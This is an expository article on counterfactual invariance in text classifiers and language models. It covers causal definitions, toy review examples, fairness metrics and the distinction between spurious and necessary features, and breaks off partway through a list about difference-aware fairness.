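# Counterfactual Invariance and Irrelevant Context in Text Models

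## Text models, unwanted attributes and counterfactuals

A text model is counterfactually invariant to a feature of its input if its prediction would have been the same had that feature been different and everything else about the text had not changed. For example, on most views, a classifier that detects abusive comments should not change its prediction because a comment mentions one religion rather than another. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the property for text classifiers, formalizing the existing practice of swapping a word and checking whether the output changed. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trace the idea to fairness research by Kusner and colleagues (2017), who considered a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the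 person belonged to another demographic group.

### What a text model computes

A text model is a function that takes a string, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). A classifier returns a score, such as the probability that a comment is toxic, or a label based on comparing the score with a threshold. A reward model, which developers use to train language models, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. A language model returns a probability distribution over possible answers, and the user gets one draw from it.

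What counts as "the same prediction" depends on the kind of output. Two scores match if they agree within some tolerance. Labels can hide changes in the score, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "toxic" if the threshold is 0.5. Two free-text answers will usually differ in wording even when the prompt is unchanged, so Demir and colleagues require similar conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone rather than identical strings.

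The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), in which a toxicity classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, though neither sentence is rude. The likely explanation is that words such as "gay" appear relatively often in training comments labelled "toxic", so a classifier that treats the word itself as a warning sign will often be right on comments of that kind. A correlation like this, between a feature of the text and the label, is called spurious when the analyst thinks the model should not use it, even though it is really present in the data.

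Besides being unfair, a model that relies on the wrong feature may fail on new data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts diagnoses from patients' records at several hospitals. Hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff format notes, so formatting predicts the diagnosis in the training records but misleads the classifier at a new hospital. The problem persists in newer systems. Demir and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to earn high reward, improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

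Z denotes the attribute in question and X denotes the text. The counterfactual text X(z) is the text that would have resulted if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Anyone who can run a model can easily compute its prediction on X(z) once they have that text, but obtaining the text is difficult.

Swapping one word seems enough to produce the counterfactual text in the toxicity example, but it doesn't work for the review "Great shoes! They arrived a day early and fit perfectly." Changing the adjective gives "Bad shoes! They arrived a day early and fit perfectly", which no disappointed customer would write. The counterfactual review would be a complaint about the same pair of shoes in the same customer's voice, but we don't observe it. Defining that text, and explaining what we can learn without it, requires some terms from causal inference.

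### Causal vocabulary, with reviews

Statisticians call the different versions of an outcome potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the number of helpful votes a customer's review would get if it were positive, and Y(0) the number it would get if it were negative. Only one of the two happens, so *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the framework as treating causal questions as a missing data problem. The effect for one review, Y(1) − Y(0), usually can't be determined. The average treatment effect, the mean of that difference over all reviews, can sometimes be estimated, and this would be easy if a website could randomly choose which customers would be pleased.

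A structural causal model adds an account of where the outcomes come from. It has one equation for each variable, and each equation has a noise variable that stands for everything the model leaves out. In the notation of Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, a variable X_j is set to f_j(Pa(X_j), N_j), where Pa(X_j) are its direct causes and N_j is its noise. A bare model of shoe reviews would be:

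- sentiment: Z := f_Z(N_Z)
- text: X := f_X(Z, N_X)
- helpful votes: Y := f_Y(X, N_Y)

N_X includes the customer's vocabulary and patience and the facts about this particular pair of shoes, and N_Y includes factors such as who happened to be browsing that week. We intervene on sentiment by replacing the equation for Z with a fixed value z, leaving the other equations and all the noise values unchanged. The second equation then produces the text X(z). "All else the same" means that the noise is the same. This step assumes what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, which means that the equation for the text still holds when something outside the system sets the sentiment. The assumption could fail if, for example, the seller pays a reviewer to sound pleased, because that reviewer may not write like one who liked the shoes.

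A question is counterfactual in the strict sense when it keeps the noise fixed. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. On average, your call has no effect, since heads and tails each win half the time. But on that same flip, calling tails would have won you $10,000. For a review classifier, counterfactual invariance likewise concerns individual reviews. The classifier could give positive and negative reviews the same average score even though changing the sentiment of any one review would change its score.

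Confounding occurs when a common cause produces an association between two variables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 1,000 book reviews, of which 800 are positive, and 1,000 clothing reviews, of which 200 are positive. Readers mark 60% of book reviews and 20% of clothing reviews as helpful, whatever the sentiment. Then 520 of the 1,000 positive reviews are helpful (480 for books, 40 for clothing), compared with 280 of the 1,000 negative ones. Product type causes this entire gap of 24 percentage points.

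The same figures show conditional independence. Two variables are independent conditional on a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Among book reviews alone, positive and negative reviews are equally likely to be helpful, and the same is true among clothing reviews, so sentiment and helpfulness are independent given product type. In the older phrase, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), product type "screens off" sentiment from helpfulness. Conditional independence matters so much in this field because anyone can check it, at least roughly, in ordinary records, without counterfactual text.

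Selection can also create an association. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror films in the dataset will have better ratings than romantic comedies, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

The underlying idea is the collider, a variable that two others both cause. The text of a film review is a collider because the writer's opinion and the film's genre both affect it. Opinion and genre may be unrelated across all reviews but related among reviews with a given wording. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, then knowing the genre helps predict the rating in a review that mentions him. Selection works the same way, because a film's inclusion in the dataset depends on both its genre and its quality, and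 studying only the dataset means conditioning on inclusion. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes a medical example, Berkson's bias, in which risk factors that are unrelated in the population can be negatively associated among hospital patients.

So an analyst should hold a confounder fixed and leave a collider alone, but the data may not show which role a variable plays. In the book and clothing example, the figures would look the same if a cheerful mood led customers to buy books and books then drew the votes. Mood would then have a real effect on votes, and comparing reviews within each product type would hide it. More reviews would not help, because the two causal stories imply the same independences. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know how the reviews came about.

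### Two review problems

Veitch and colleagues use a pair of prediction problems that look alike and have opposite causal structure.

In one example, the task is to predict how many helpful votes a product review gets, and the attribute is sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, which the analyst does not want. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label, which makes this prediction in the causal direction. Sentiment and votes can be associated because of a common cause such as product type. They can also be associated through the text, for example if enthusiastic customers write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that ignores everything sentiment affects loses that useful signal along with the spurious one.

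In the other example, the task is to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, and the attribute is genre. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating. The reviewer forms an opinion of the film before writing, so the label causes the text and the prediction is anti-causal. Genre and rating may be associated because fans of romantic comedies give more stars than fans of horror, or because of how the films were chosen. Whether a predictor should use genre depends on its purpose. A site that wants the best guess at a missing rating might reasonably use it, while a study of what critics praise in films might not.

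In both problems, the records include the attribute or something close to it. Genre labels are easy to find, and a review's star rating can stand in for its sentiment. Real applications often lack such records.

### Four grades of assurance

Claims that a model is invariant, or nearly so, rest on very different kinds of support: proofs, statistical bounds, causal estimates and training heuristics.

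A proof of invariance covers every input in a stated set. Garg and colleagues discuss a method they call blindness, which replaces each identity term on a list with one placeholder token before the classifier runs. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become the same string, so the classifier returns the same value for both. This proof needs no data or causal assumptions and covers even comments that nobody has tested, but it doesn't extend to inputs outside the set. For example, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the religious groups are replaced, because "church" and "temple" remain. For sentiment, it is hard to see what the list would even contain, since customers can express displeasure in so many ways. Invariance is also no evidence of quality, since a classifier that returns 0.5 for every input is invariant to every attribute.

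A statistical bound on a model's failure rate applies only to a stated way of sampling inputs. If an evaluator independently draws 300 pairs of prompts and finds none on which the model's answers differ improperly, the failure rate under that sampling method is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This is because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 draws in slightly under 5% of such tests. *Lumos* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind for language models. It takes a set of prompts that differ only in, say, the gender of the person mentioned, puts the same randomly sampled prefix before each, and has a judge decide whether the responses differ in meaning. The paper calls this certification, a word that other work reserves for proofs. The result bounds the failure rate for that distribution of prefixes, by that judge's standards. It does not show that any particular prompt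 is safe, and it does not cover a deliberate search for the worst prefix, which is not a sample from that distribution.

In the book and clothing example, averaging the within-type differences gives an effect of sentiment on votes of zero, but this is the true average effect only under conditions that Feder and colleagues set out. Product type must account for all the confounding (conditional ignorability), and each product type must have a chance of both positive and negative reviews (positivity). "Positive sentiment" must also be well defined (consistency), which is doubtful for text, since gushing, mild approval and sarcasm may affect readers differently. Collecting more reviews narrows the margin of error but does not correct for a confounder that nobody recorded. Tests with edited prompts also rest on assumptions. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that benchmarks built on pairs of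 prompts with different demographic terms implicitly treat every difference in output as an effect of the term. It uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline for how much the output changes anyway.

A training heuristic is a change to how developers train a model that they expect will make the result depend less on the attribute. They may add edited copies of the training texts with the label unchanged, or add a penalty to the training objective. Veitch and colleagues write of "the hope" that their own penalties will lead to invariance. A reader can't conclude anything about the finished model from the use of a heuristic alone. Training trades the penalty against accuracy, and a model that behaves well on the edited pairs it trained on may still react to a word that was not among them. Any claim about the model needs evidence from examining it after training, and is only as strong as that examination.

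## What counterfactual invariance means

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) almost everywhere, for all values z and z'. "Almost everywhere" permits exceptions whose total probability is zero. For texts, the equation must therefore hold for any two texts that have some chance of being the versions of one writer's text under z and z'. The definition does not constrain other pairs. If no customer's review of a pair of shoes would have become a review of a hat under a different sentiment, the predictor may give the two reviews different scores.

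### The part of a text that the attribute leaves alone

An invariant predictor can use only the part of X that Z does not affect, which Veitch and colleagues write as X_Z^⊥. This part is all the information that can be computed from the text and would be the same under every value of Z. It need not be a particular set of words.

Suppose there are only four possible reviews: "Great shoes", "Bad shoes", "Great hat" and "Bad hat". The customer's sentiment determines the adjective and their purchase determines the noun. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment must make the same prediction for both shoe reviews and the same prediction for both hat reviews, but its predictions for shoes and hats can differ. Here X_Z^⊥ is the noun.

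The same reasoning works for any finite list of texts. Two texts are linked if some writer would have produced one under z and the other under z'. An invariant predictor must give linked texts the same value, and therefore also texts joined by a chain of links. This can force it to ignore a lot of information. Suppose some hat buyers would write "Great hat" if pleased and "Bad purchase" if displeased, while some shoe buyers would write "Great shoes" if pleased and "Bad purchase" if displeased. The predictor must then score "Great hat" and "Great shoes" alike, even though no customer would have written about the other product.

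A lemma by Veitch and colleagues states that X_Z^⊥ exists if Z is discrete, meaning that it takes separate values such as genres or star ratings, and that f is invariant if and only if f(X) can be computed from X_Z^⊥. The "only if" direction is simple. If f is invariant, f(X) equals f(X(z)) for any z, so anyone who knew all the potential texts could compute the prediction without knowing which one the customer wrote. The prediction therefore uses only information that the actual text shares with the set of potential texts, and the proof defines X_Z^⊥ as that shared information. Discreteness matters because the proof treats X as the text that corresponds to the value of Z in a list of potential texts. If Z were a continuous intensity of feeling, there would be no such list, and the lemma would need a technical condition that lets one probability model describe all the potential texts jointly.

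The other direction also requires that each value of Z be possible for each kind of writer, a condition the lemma leaves out. Suppose every shoe buyer is pleased and every hat buyer is displeased. The noun then determines the output of a classifier that uses only the adjective, so the classifier meets the lemma's criterion. But it is not invariant, because its prediction for a shoe buyer would have changed had that customer been displeased.

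An attribute can affect the whole input without changing a prediction. In an example by Fawkes and Evans, Z and two noise variables, N_X and N_Y, are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. X equals N_X, plus 2 if Z = 1. Y equals N_Y, plus 1 if X is even.

| N_X | X if Z = 0 | X if Z = 1 | Is X even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | yes in both cases |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | no in both cases |

Changing Z always changes X, and changing X from 0 to 1 would change Y. But changing Z never changes Y, because adding 2 to a number does not change whether it is even. The causal graph is Z → X → Y, so an attribute can have no effect on an outcome even when a causal path connects them. Here X_Z^⊥ is whether X is even.

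This example depends on an exact coincidence. If there were any chance that Z would add 1 instead of 2, Y would no longer be invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove a general result for discrete variables: in almost all causal models, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if we drew the probabilities of the noise values at random. If we treat the whole text as one variable that sentiment affects, the only invariant predictors are nearly always constants.

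I think this result is less discouraging than it looks, because analysts don't choose causal models at random. An analyst may have good reason to believe that sentiment never changes which product a customer bought, and can then treat the product as a separate variable. But the analyst has to justify that belief, and even if it is true of the customer, it may not hold for the text, as with the vague review "Bad purchase".

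### Equal distributions

Definitions weaker than Veitch and colleagues' require only that groups of predictions have the same distribution.

Fawkes and Evans define the first three of the following notions, using a general variable Y that can stand for a model's prediction:

- Almost-sure invariance: Y(z) = Y(z') with probability 1, for all z and z'.
- Functional invariance: the variable f(X) is almost surely invariant. This is Veitch and colleagues' definition.
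- Distributional invariance given covariates W: among cases that share a value of W and in which the attribute really was z, the outcomes Y(z) and Y(z') have the same distribution. Fawkes and Evans adapted it from Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, adding the condition Z = z.
- Interventional invariance: P(Y | do(Z = z)) = P(Y | do(Z = z')), where do(Z = z) means setting the attribute to z for everyone. Veitch and colleagues discuss this version and note that it is weaker than their own.

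In the distributional version, W might be the product type. For positive reviews of books, for example, Y(z) describes the predictions for the actual reviews, and Y(z') describes what the predictions for those same reviews would have been if the customers had been displeased.

Almost-sure invariance implies distributional invariance for every choice of W, because variables that are equal have equal distributions in any subgroup. Distributional invariance implies interventional invariance, because averaging over subgroups preserves the equality. The reverse fails if effects cancel across subgroups. Suppose half of all reviews are of books and half are of clothing, and that making a review negative raises a book review's score from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers a clothing review's score from 0.8 to 0.2. Half the scores are 0.2 and half are 0.8 whichever sentiment we impose, so interventional invariance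 holds, but distributional invariance given product type does not.

A more detailed W makes the distributional requirement stricter. Fawkes and Evans prove that distributional invariance given W guarantees almost-sure invariance when W includes the outcome Y. Among cases where Y is 0.7, the actual distribution of Y puts all its probability on 0.7, so the counterfactual distribution must do the same. Because X determines f(X), f is therefore functionally invariant if and only if f(X) is distributionally invariant given X.

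### The exclusive-or example

Fawkes and Evans show with a small model that matching distributions are not enough without that condition. In the model, Z and U are independent fair coins, and Y is their exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

As a text classifier, this might be a model that predicts "helpful" for positive reviews without an exclamation mark and for negative reviews with one. Let Z = 1 for a positive review and U = 1 for a customer who uses exclamation marks, and suppose half of customers use them, whether their review is positive or negative. The classifier would then call half of the reviews helpful if every review were positive, and also if every review were negative. The same holds within any group of customers defined by characteristics that are independent of their punctuation. The classifier therefore satisfies interventional invariance, and distributional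 invariance given any such characteristics.

But Y(0) = U and Y(1) = 1 − U are never equal. Changing the sentiment reverses the prediction for every review, so the flip rate is 100% even though the average treatment effect is zero. Conditioning on the text reveals the effect because the text includes the punctuation, which determines U. With U fixed, "Great shoes" gets "helpful" and its counterpart "Bad shoes" gets "not helpful".

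The same can happen with numerical scores. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives an example in which U is uniform between 0 and 1. The two potential outcomes are (U, U) in one world and (U, 1 − U) in another. Each outcome taken alone is uniform in both worlds, but if an item scores 0.9 under one value of the attribute, it would score 0.9 under the other value in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

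### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a protected attribute A, such as race, and a person's other recorded features X. They define a predictor Ŷ as counterfactually fair if, for every y and every other value a' of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

U stands for the noise variables. To compute the right side, an analyst infers from the person's record which noise values are likely, replaces the equation for A with a', and then recomputes everything that depends on A, including the prediction. This is the distributional definition with W = X, so it amounts to functional invariance when the predictor is a fixed function of X. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, write it as f(X(a)) = f(X(a')).

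Kusner and colleagues also allow the predictor to use A. In one of their examples, an insurer predicts accident rates. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive. If the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, a regression on X alone is unfair because changing A changes X and therefore the prediction. A regression on both X and A gives (γ/β)(X − αA) = γU, which does not depend on race. Withholding race from the insurer's model would therefore make its predictions depend on race. A text classifier that sees only the text can make this kind of correction only if the text reveals the attribute.

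They tested their approach by predicting first-year grades from the records of 21,790 US law students. The root-mean-square error was 0.873 for a model that used every feature, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two predictors built to be counterfactually fair. When they simulated a change in students' race, the predictions of the model without race and sex still shifted. The simulation came from their causal model, in which a student's unobserved knowledge affects grades and test scores, so the result depends on that model being right.

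Random predictors complicate the definition. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version, which requires Ŷ under a and Ŷ under a' to be equal with probability 1, and note that it matches their main version if Ŷ is a deterministic function of U and X. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, describes the cases where the two versions differ as essentially useless in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). But language models usually sample their answers, so almost none of them would satisfy the stricter version.

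The main version can be too lenient. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time to the actual prompt, and the counterfactual prompt is equally likely to be either of two texts, one that always gets "yes" and one that never does. The answer distributions match, although the probability of "yes" changes whichever text is the true counterfactual. Applying functional invariance to the model's probabilities, which are a fixed function of the prompt, avoids both problems.

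Later work also uses the name for weaker conditions. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that its version holds exactly when, among people with the same value of a latent variable V, predictions have the same distribution in every group. The exclusive-or classifier would meet this condition if V did not include the customer's punctuation.

### The word in the text and the person who wrote it

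In "Some people are gay", Z could be the group the sentence names, so setting Z to "straight" changes one word. But Z could also be the writer's sexual orientation, in which case X(z) is what the writer would have written if their orientation had been z. They might have commented on another subject, drawing on other experiences, or written the same sentence, since a straight person can also write "Some people are gay".

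A model can be invariant in one sense and not the other. A classifier that replaces all listed identity terms with a placeholder is invariant to swaps among those terms, but it may still penalize a dialect that members of one group use more often. Now suppose an editor assigns headlines to reporters at random and dictates their wording. A classifier that penalizes the word "gay" is still invariant to the reporters' identities, because those identities never affect the text.

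Kusner and colleagues treat experiments that randomize names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception". Such an experiment measures how a reader responds to the name, but not any effect race had on the applicant's schooling or work history.

When Z is the writer's identity, it is often unclear what the counterfactual is. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm has rated as high-risk. The counterfactual in which Bob is White could be one where he was born to White parents, or one where his parents were born to White parents. He might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle the question. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which counterfactual worlds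 to consider. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race at a particular time as shorthand for many more specific interventions, even if nobody could carry them all out together. That defends talk of race as a cause, but X(z) is not a definite text until someone lists the specific interventions. The name at the top of a CV is a much clearer choice of Z than race.

### Which definition a test addresses

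| Test or metric | What the evaluator compares | Definition it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The predicted answer for each text and its edited copy | Functional, for the edits tried; misses score changes that leave the answer the same |
| Mean absolute score difference | The scores for each text and its edited copy | Functional, for the edits tried |
| Average treatment effect | Mean output under z and under z' | Interventional, for means only |
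| Score distributions after randomizing Z | All scores under z and under z' | Interventional; distributional if compared within values of W |
| Simulation from a fitted causal model | Predictions for one person under each value of A | Counterfactual fairness, if the model is right |
| Demographic parity | Rates of positive predictions in different groups | None directly |
| Equalized odds | The same rates among people with the same true label | None directly |
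| Calibration | How often the label is positive in each group, given the same prediction | None directly |

The first two rows assume that the edited copy is X(z'). Veitch and colleagues ensured this in one experiment by attaching a meaningless suffix to common words according to a coin flip, so that swapping the suffix gave exactly the counterfactual text. Swapping adjectives in a review only roughly approximates the counterfactual. If a pair is genuine and could occur, a single difference in the predictions disproves functional invariance, but no number of matching pairs proves that it holds for untested texts.

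Group metrics such as demographic parity compare different people, or texts by different writers, so an invariant model can fail them. In the invented data, 800 of the 1,000 book reviews are positive, and 200 of the 1,000 clothing reviews are positive. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for all book reviews and no clothing reviews is invariant to sentiment if sentiment never affects which product a review is about. But it predicts "helpful" for 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones.

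A model can also satisfy demographic parity without being invariant, as Silva shows in reply to a paper that claimed the two were equivalent. Suppose a person's test score would be X_0 in one group and X_1 in the other, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The predictor reports how many standard deviations the person scored above their own group's mean. This output has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But if ρ is 0.5, someone who is 2 standard deviations above the mean in their own group would, on average, have been only 1 above it in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1, and ρ can't be estimated from the data because nobody has both scores. Certain causal graphs do connect invariance to particular group metrics, but the connection depends on the graph's assumptions.

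## Deciding which attributes should not matter

Every definition of invariance takes the attribute Z as given, so the analyst has to decide beforehand that Z is irrelevant. For example, if Z is whether a review contains the word "not", a classifier that ignores the word will be invariant to Z but will misread "not good". The definitions allow this because they only compare predictions with one another, not with the correct answer.

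Machine-learning researchers rarely use a causal argument to decide which attributes should not matter. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 44% of the publications reviewed, was that the correlation would not generalize to new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). These reasons can conflict. For example, a person might well use a film's genre to guess its star rating, even where genre is irrelevant to the task.

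### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers had been using "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. A director's name is usually irrelevant to whether a review is positive, since replacing Spielberg with someone else does not change the sentiment. The word "not", by contrast, is needed to label "The film is not good" correctly, even though a model that predicts "negative" whenever it sees "not" will make mistakes.

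They express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) of a feature x for a label y is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature, among texts that have both x and y. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the label would become y if someone put the feature in, among texts that have neither. Writing Y(x) for the label a text would have with the feature set to x:

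- PN = P(Y(not x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y)
- PS = P(Y(x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

In these eight invented reviews, the feature is "not", the label is "negative", and the edit swaps "not" with "really".

| Review | Label | Review after the swap | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is not good | negative | The plot is really good | positive |
| The ending is not clever | negative | The ending is really clever | positive |
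| The jokes are not funny | negative | The jokes are really funny | positive |
| It is dull and not short | negative | It is dull and really short | negative |
| The cast is really good | positive | The cast is not good | negative |
| It is lovely and really sad | positive | It is lovely and not sad | positive |
| It is superb and really long | positive | It is superb and not long | positive |
| It is great and really short | positive | It is great and not short | positive |

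Removing "not" changes three of the four negative labels, so its probability of necessity (PN) is 0.75. Adding it makes one of the four positive reviews negative, so its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.25. Ending a review with "!!" changes no label, so its PN and PS are both 0.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS (probability of sufficiency), which is 0.75 for "not" and 1 for "!!". They acknowledge that, read strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious, because context can change any word's effect. PN (probability of necessity) separates the two cases. A model should be invariant to "!!" but should use "not" together with the words around it. The name "Titanic" is irrelevant in most reviews but matters in one that calls another film as good as "Titanic".

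The distinction between necessary and irrelevant features helps explain why debiasing methods, which try to remove spurious correlations, give uneven results. Joshi and colleagues ran their experiments on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Word overlap between the two sentences is a necessary feature, because replacing a shared word usually changes the answer. It is not sufficient, because "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" use the same words but neither entails the other. As an irrelevant feature, the researchers added "!!" to some hypotheses.

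One method, data balancing, discards training examples until each label is equally common in each group of examples. After balancing, a model trained on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it. A model trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. This is probably because the two kinds of pairs require different knowledge. A model needs to know synonyms to see that "the whole week" means "the entire week", and geography to infer that someone in northern Canada lives somewhere cold.

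Another method repeatedly finds and deletes a direction in the model's internal representation that reveals the feature. After about 300 rounds, most of the information about word overlap was gone, and accuracy had fallen sharply on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. Deleting the information about "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

The distinction may also explain an odd finding by Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), that debiasing can make a spurious feature easier to detect in a model's representation. If a model has learned to treat "not good" as a unit, the presence of "not" can still be detected. On a measure where higher means easier to detect, word overlap scored 3.5 before debiasing and between 3.6 and 4.2 after each of three methods. The results for "!!" were more mixed. Its score fell from 47.6 to 10.2 when they debiased by discarding examples, but the other two methods gave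 42.9 and 48.5.

Necessary features, such as word overlap, are also harder to test. An evaluator can check for reliance on "!!" by deleting it. Checking whether a model relies on overlap alone requires pairs with high overlap and different labels, which means changing other words too. RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on the inference task, correctly classified 56.2% of high-overlap pairs without entailment in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set used constructions that were rare in the training data, such as the passive voice, so part of the failure may be unrelated to overlap.

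PN and PS cannot replace the analyst's judgement of relevance, because they depend on the labels that edited texts would have. Someone has to read and label those texts, or know enough about the task to predict the labels.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, claim that all correlations between single words and labels in language understanding tasks are spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They therefore define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives information about the label, so with two labels, P(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i.

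Real datasets depart from this balance because the people who create them have habits. Suppose someone starts from a balanced source but, whenever "amazing" appears in a negative review, discards the review with probability r and draws another. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" becomes 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not reduce it. For a word that occurs n times with a positive share of p, the test statistic is z = (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), so a share of 55% gives z = 1 after 100 occurrences and z = 10 after 10,000.

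In SNLI, a large inference dataset, a three-label version of this test flagged even "for" and "to", which appeared slightly too often with the "neutral" label. Models learn such associations. When a model trained on SNLI was given a single word as input, it assigned 8 to 15 percentage points more probability to the associated label if the word had a high z than if it had a low z. The gap was only 2.2 points for a different model and dataset.

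Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that being uninformative and being invariant are different properties. A word is uninformative if the label is statistically independent of it. The label is counterfactually invariant to the word if changing the word never changes the label. His toy example is a collection of restaurant reviews, each made of a dish, a verb and an adjective. In the invented frequencies below, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi.

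| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 40% | 10% |
| Sushi | 10% | 40% |

Suppose 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, so the dish helps predict the label. But "the pizza was delicious" is still positive if we replace "pizza" with "sushi". The label is invariant to the dish, and a model that uses the dish is relying on the reviewers' tastes.

Now suppose the dish has no connection to sentiment and four endings are equally common: "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative. Each of the four words appears once in a positive ending and once in a negative one, so no word predicts the sentiment by itself. But swapping only the verb or only the adjective reverses the sentiment, so a model that was invariant to these words could not do the task.

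For every word to be uninformative, exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews must use negation. Real reviewers write "delicious" more often than "not disappointing", so adjectives are informative in ordinary collections even when no one has made a mistake. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is worth removing when the word is informative but the label is invariant to it. These correlations are also the most likely to fail on new data, since diners elsewhere may prefer sushi but are unlikely to use "delicious" as a complaint. Word frequencies alone cannot identify them, so the analyst needs to know something about the subject. Even then, neither informativeness nor invariance makes "wasn't" more suspicious than "delicious", although many researchers worry more about models that rely on negation.

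Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing individual words across labels still lets a model rely on misleading word combinations. For example, a training set could label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can memorize the word pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well leaves the same problem with triples, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn.

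Some correlations give a model useful defaults. Someone who asks who the US president is, without giving a year, normally wants the current one. A model that had learned no association between the office and its holder could not answer.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that using "amazing" helps a model classify real reviews accurately. Their claim is best read as advice for building tests of language understanding, where a model that relies on single words can score well whether or not it can combine them. The claim is a poor guide to what a deployed classifier should ignore, because it would treat "delicious" and "pizza" alike.

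### Pairs that should get different answers

Swapping one identity term for another usually leaves the correct label unchanged, but not always. "That's so gay" is arguably toxic, because people on internet forums use "gay" as an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. In Joshi's terms, "gay" has a high probability of necessity (PN) for the label "toxic" in this sentence, and a PN of zero in "Some people are gay", where the correct label is already "not toxic". A list of interchangeable identity terms therefore cannot determine which swaps should preserve the label, because the same swap can preserve it in one sentence and change it in another.

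Garg and colleagues leave asymmetric pairs out of the comparison. They identify these pairs heuristically, requiring equal scores only for swaps that start from a non-toxic comment. If a comment is toxic only because it names a vulnerable group, most swaps will make it harmless, while a harmless comment will usually remain harmless. One exception they give is a swap that turns a harmless reference to "black power" into a reference to "white power".

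*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a filter that keeps a sentence with a swapped group name only if GPT-2, an early language model, assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. Replacing "Muslims" with another group's name in a sentence about terrorism should lower its probability, so the filter would drop the pair. But if the original names the other group, replacing that name with "Muslims" should raise the probability, and the filter would keep the pair. GPT-2's probabilities reflect how often people write something, which is at best a rough clue to whether the correct label changes.

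### When equal treatment is wrong

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make a broader case against treating groups alike by default. Their argument rests on four claims:

- Some questions have correct answers that depend on group membership.
- Most fairness benchmarks reward models for ignoring groups.
- Models that do well on those benchmarks often fail to recognize legitimate differences.
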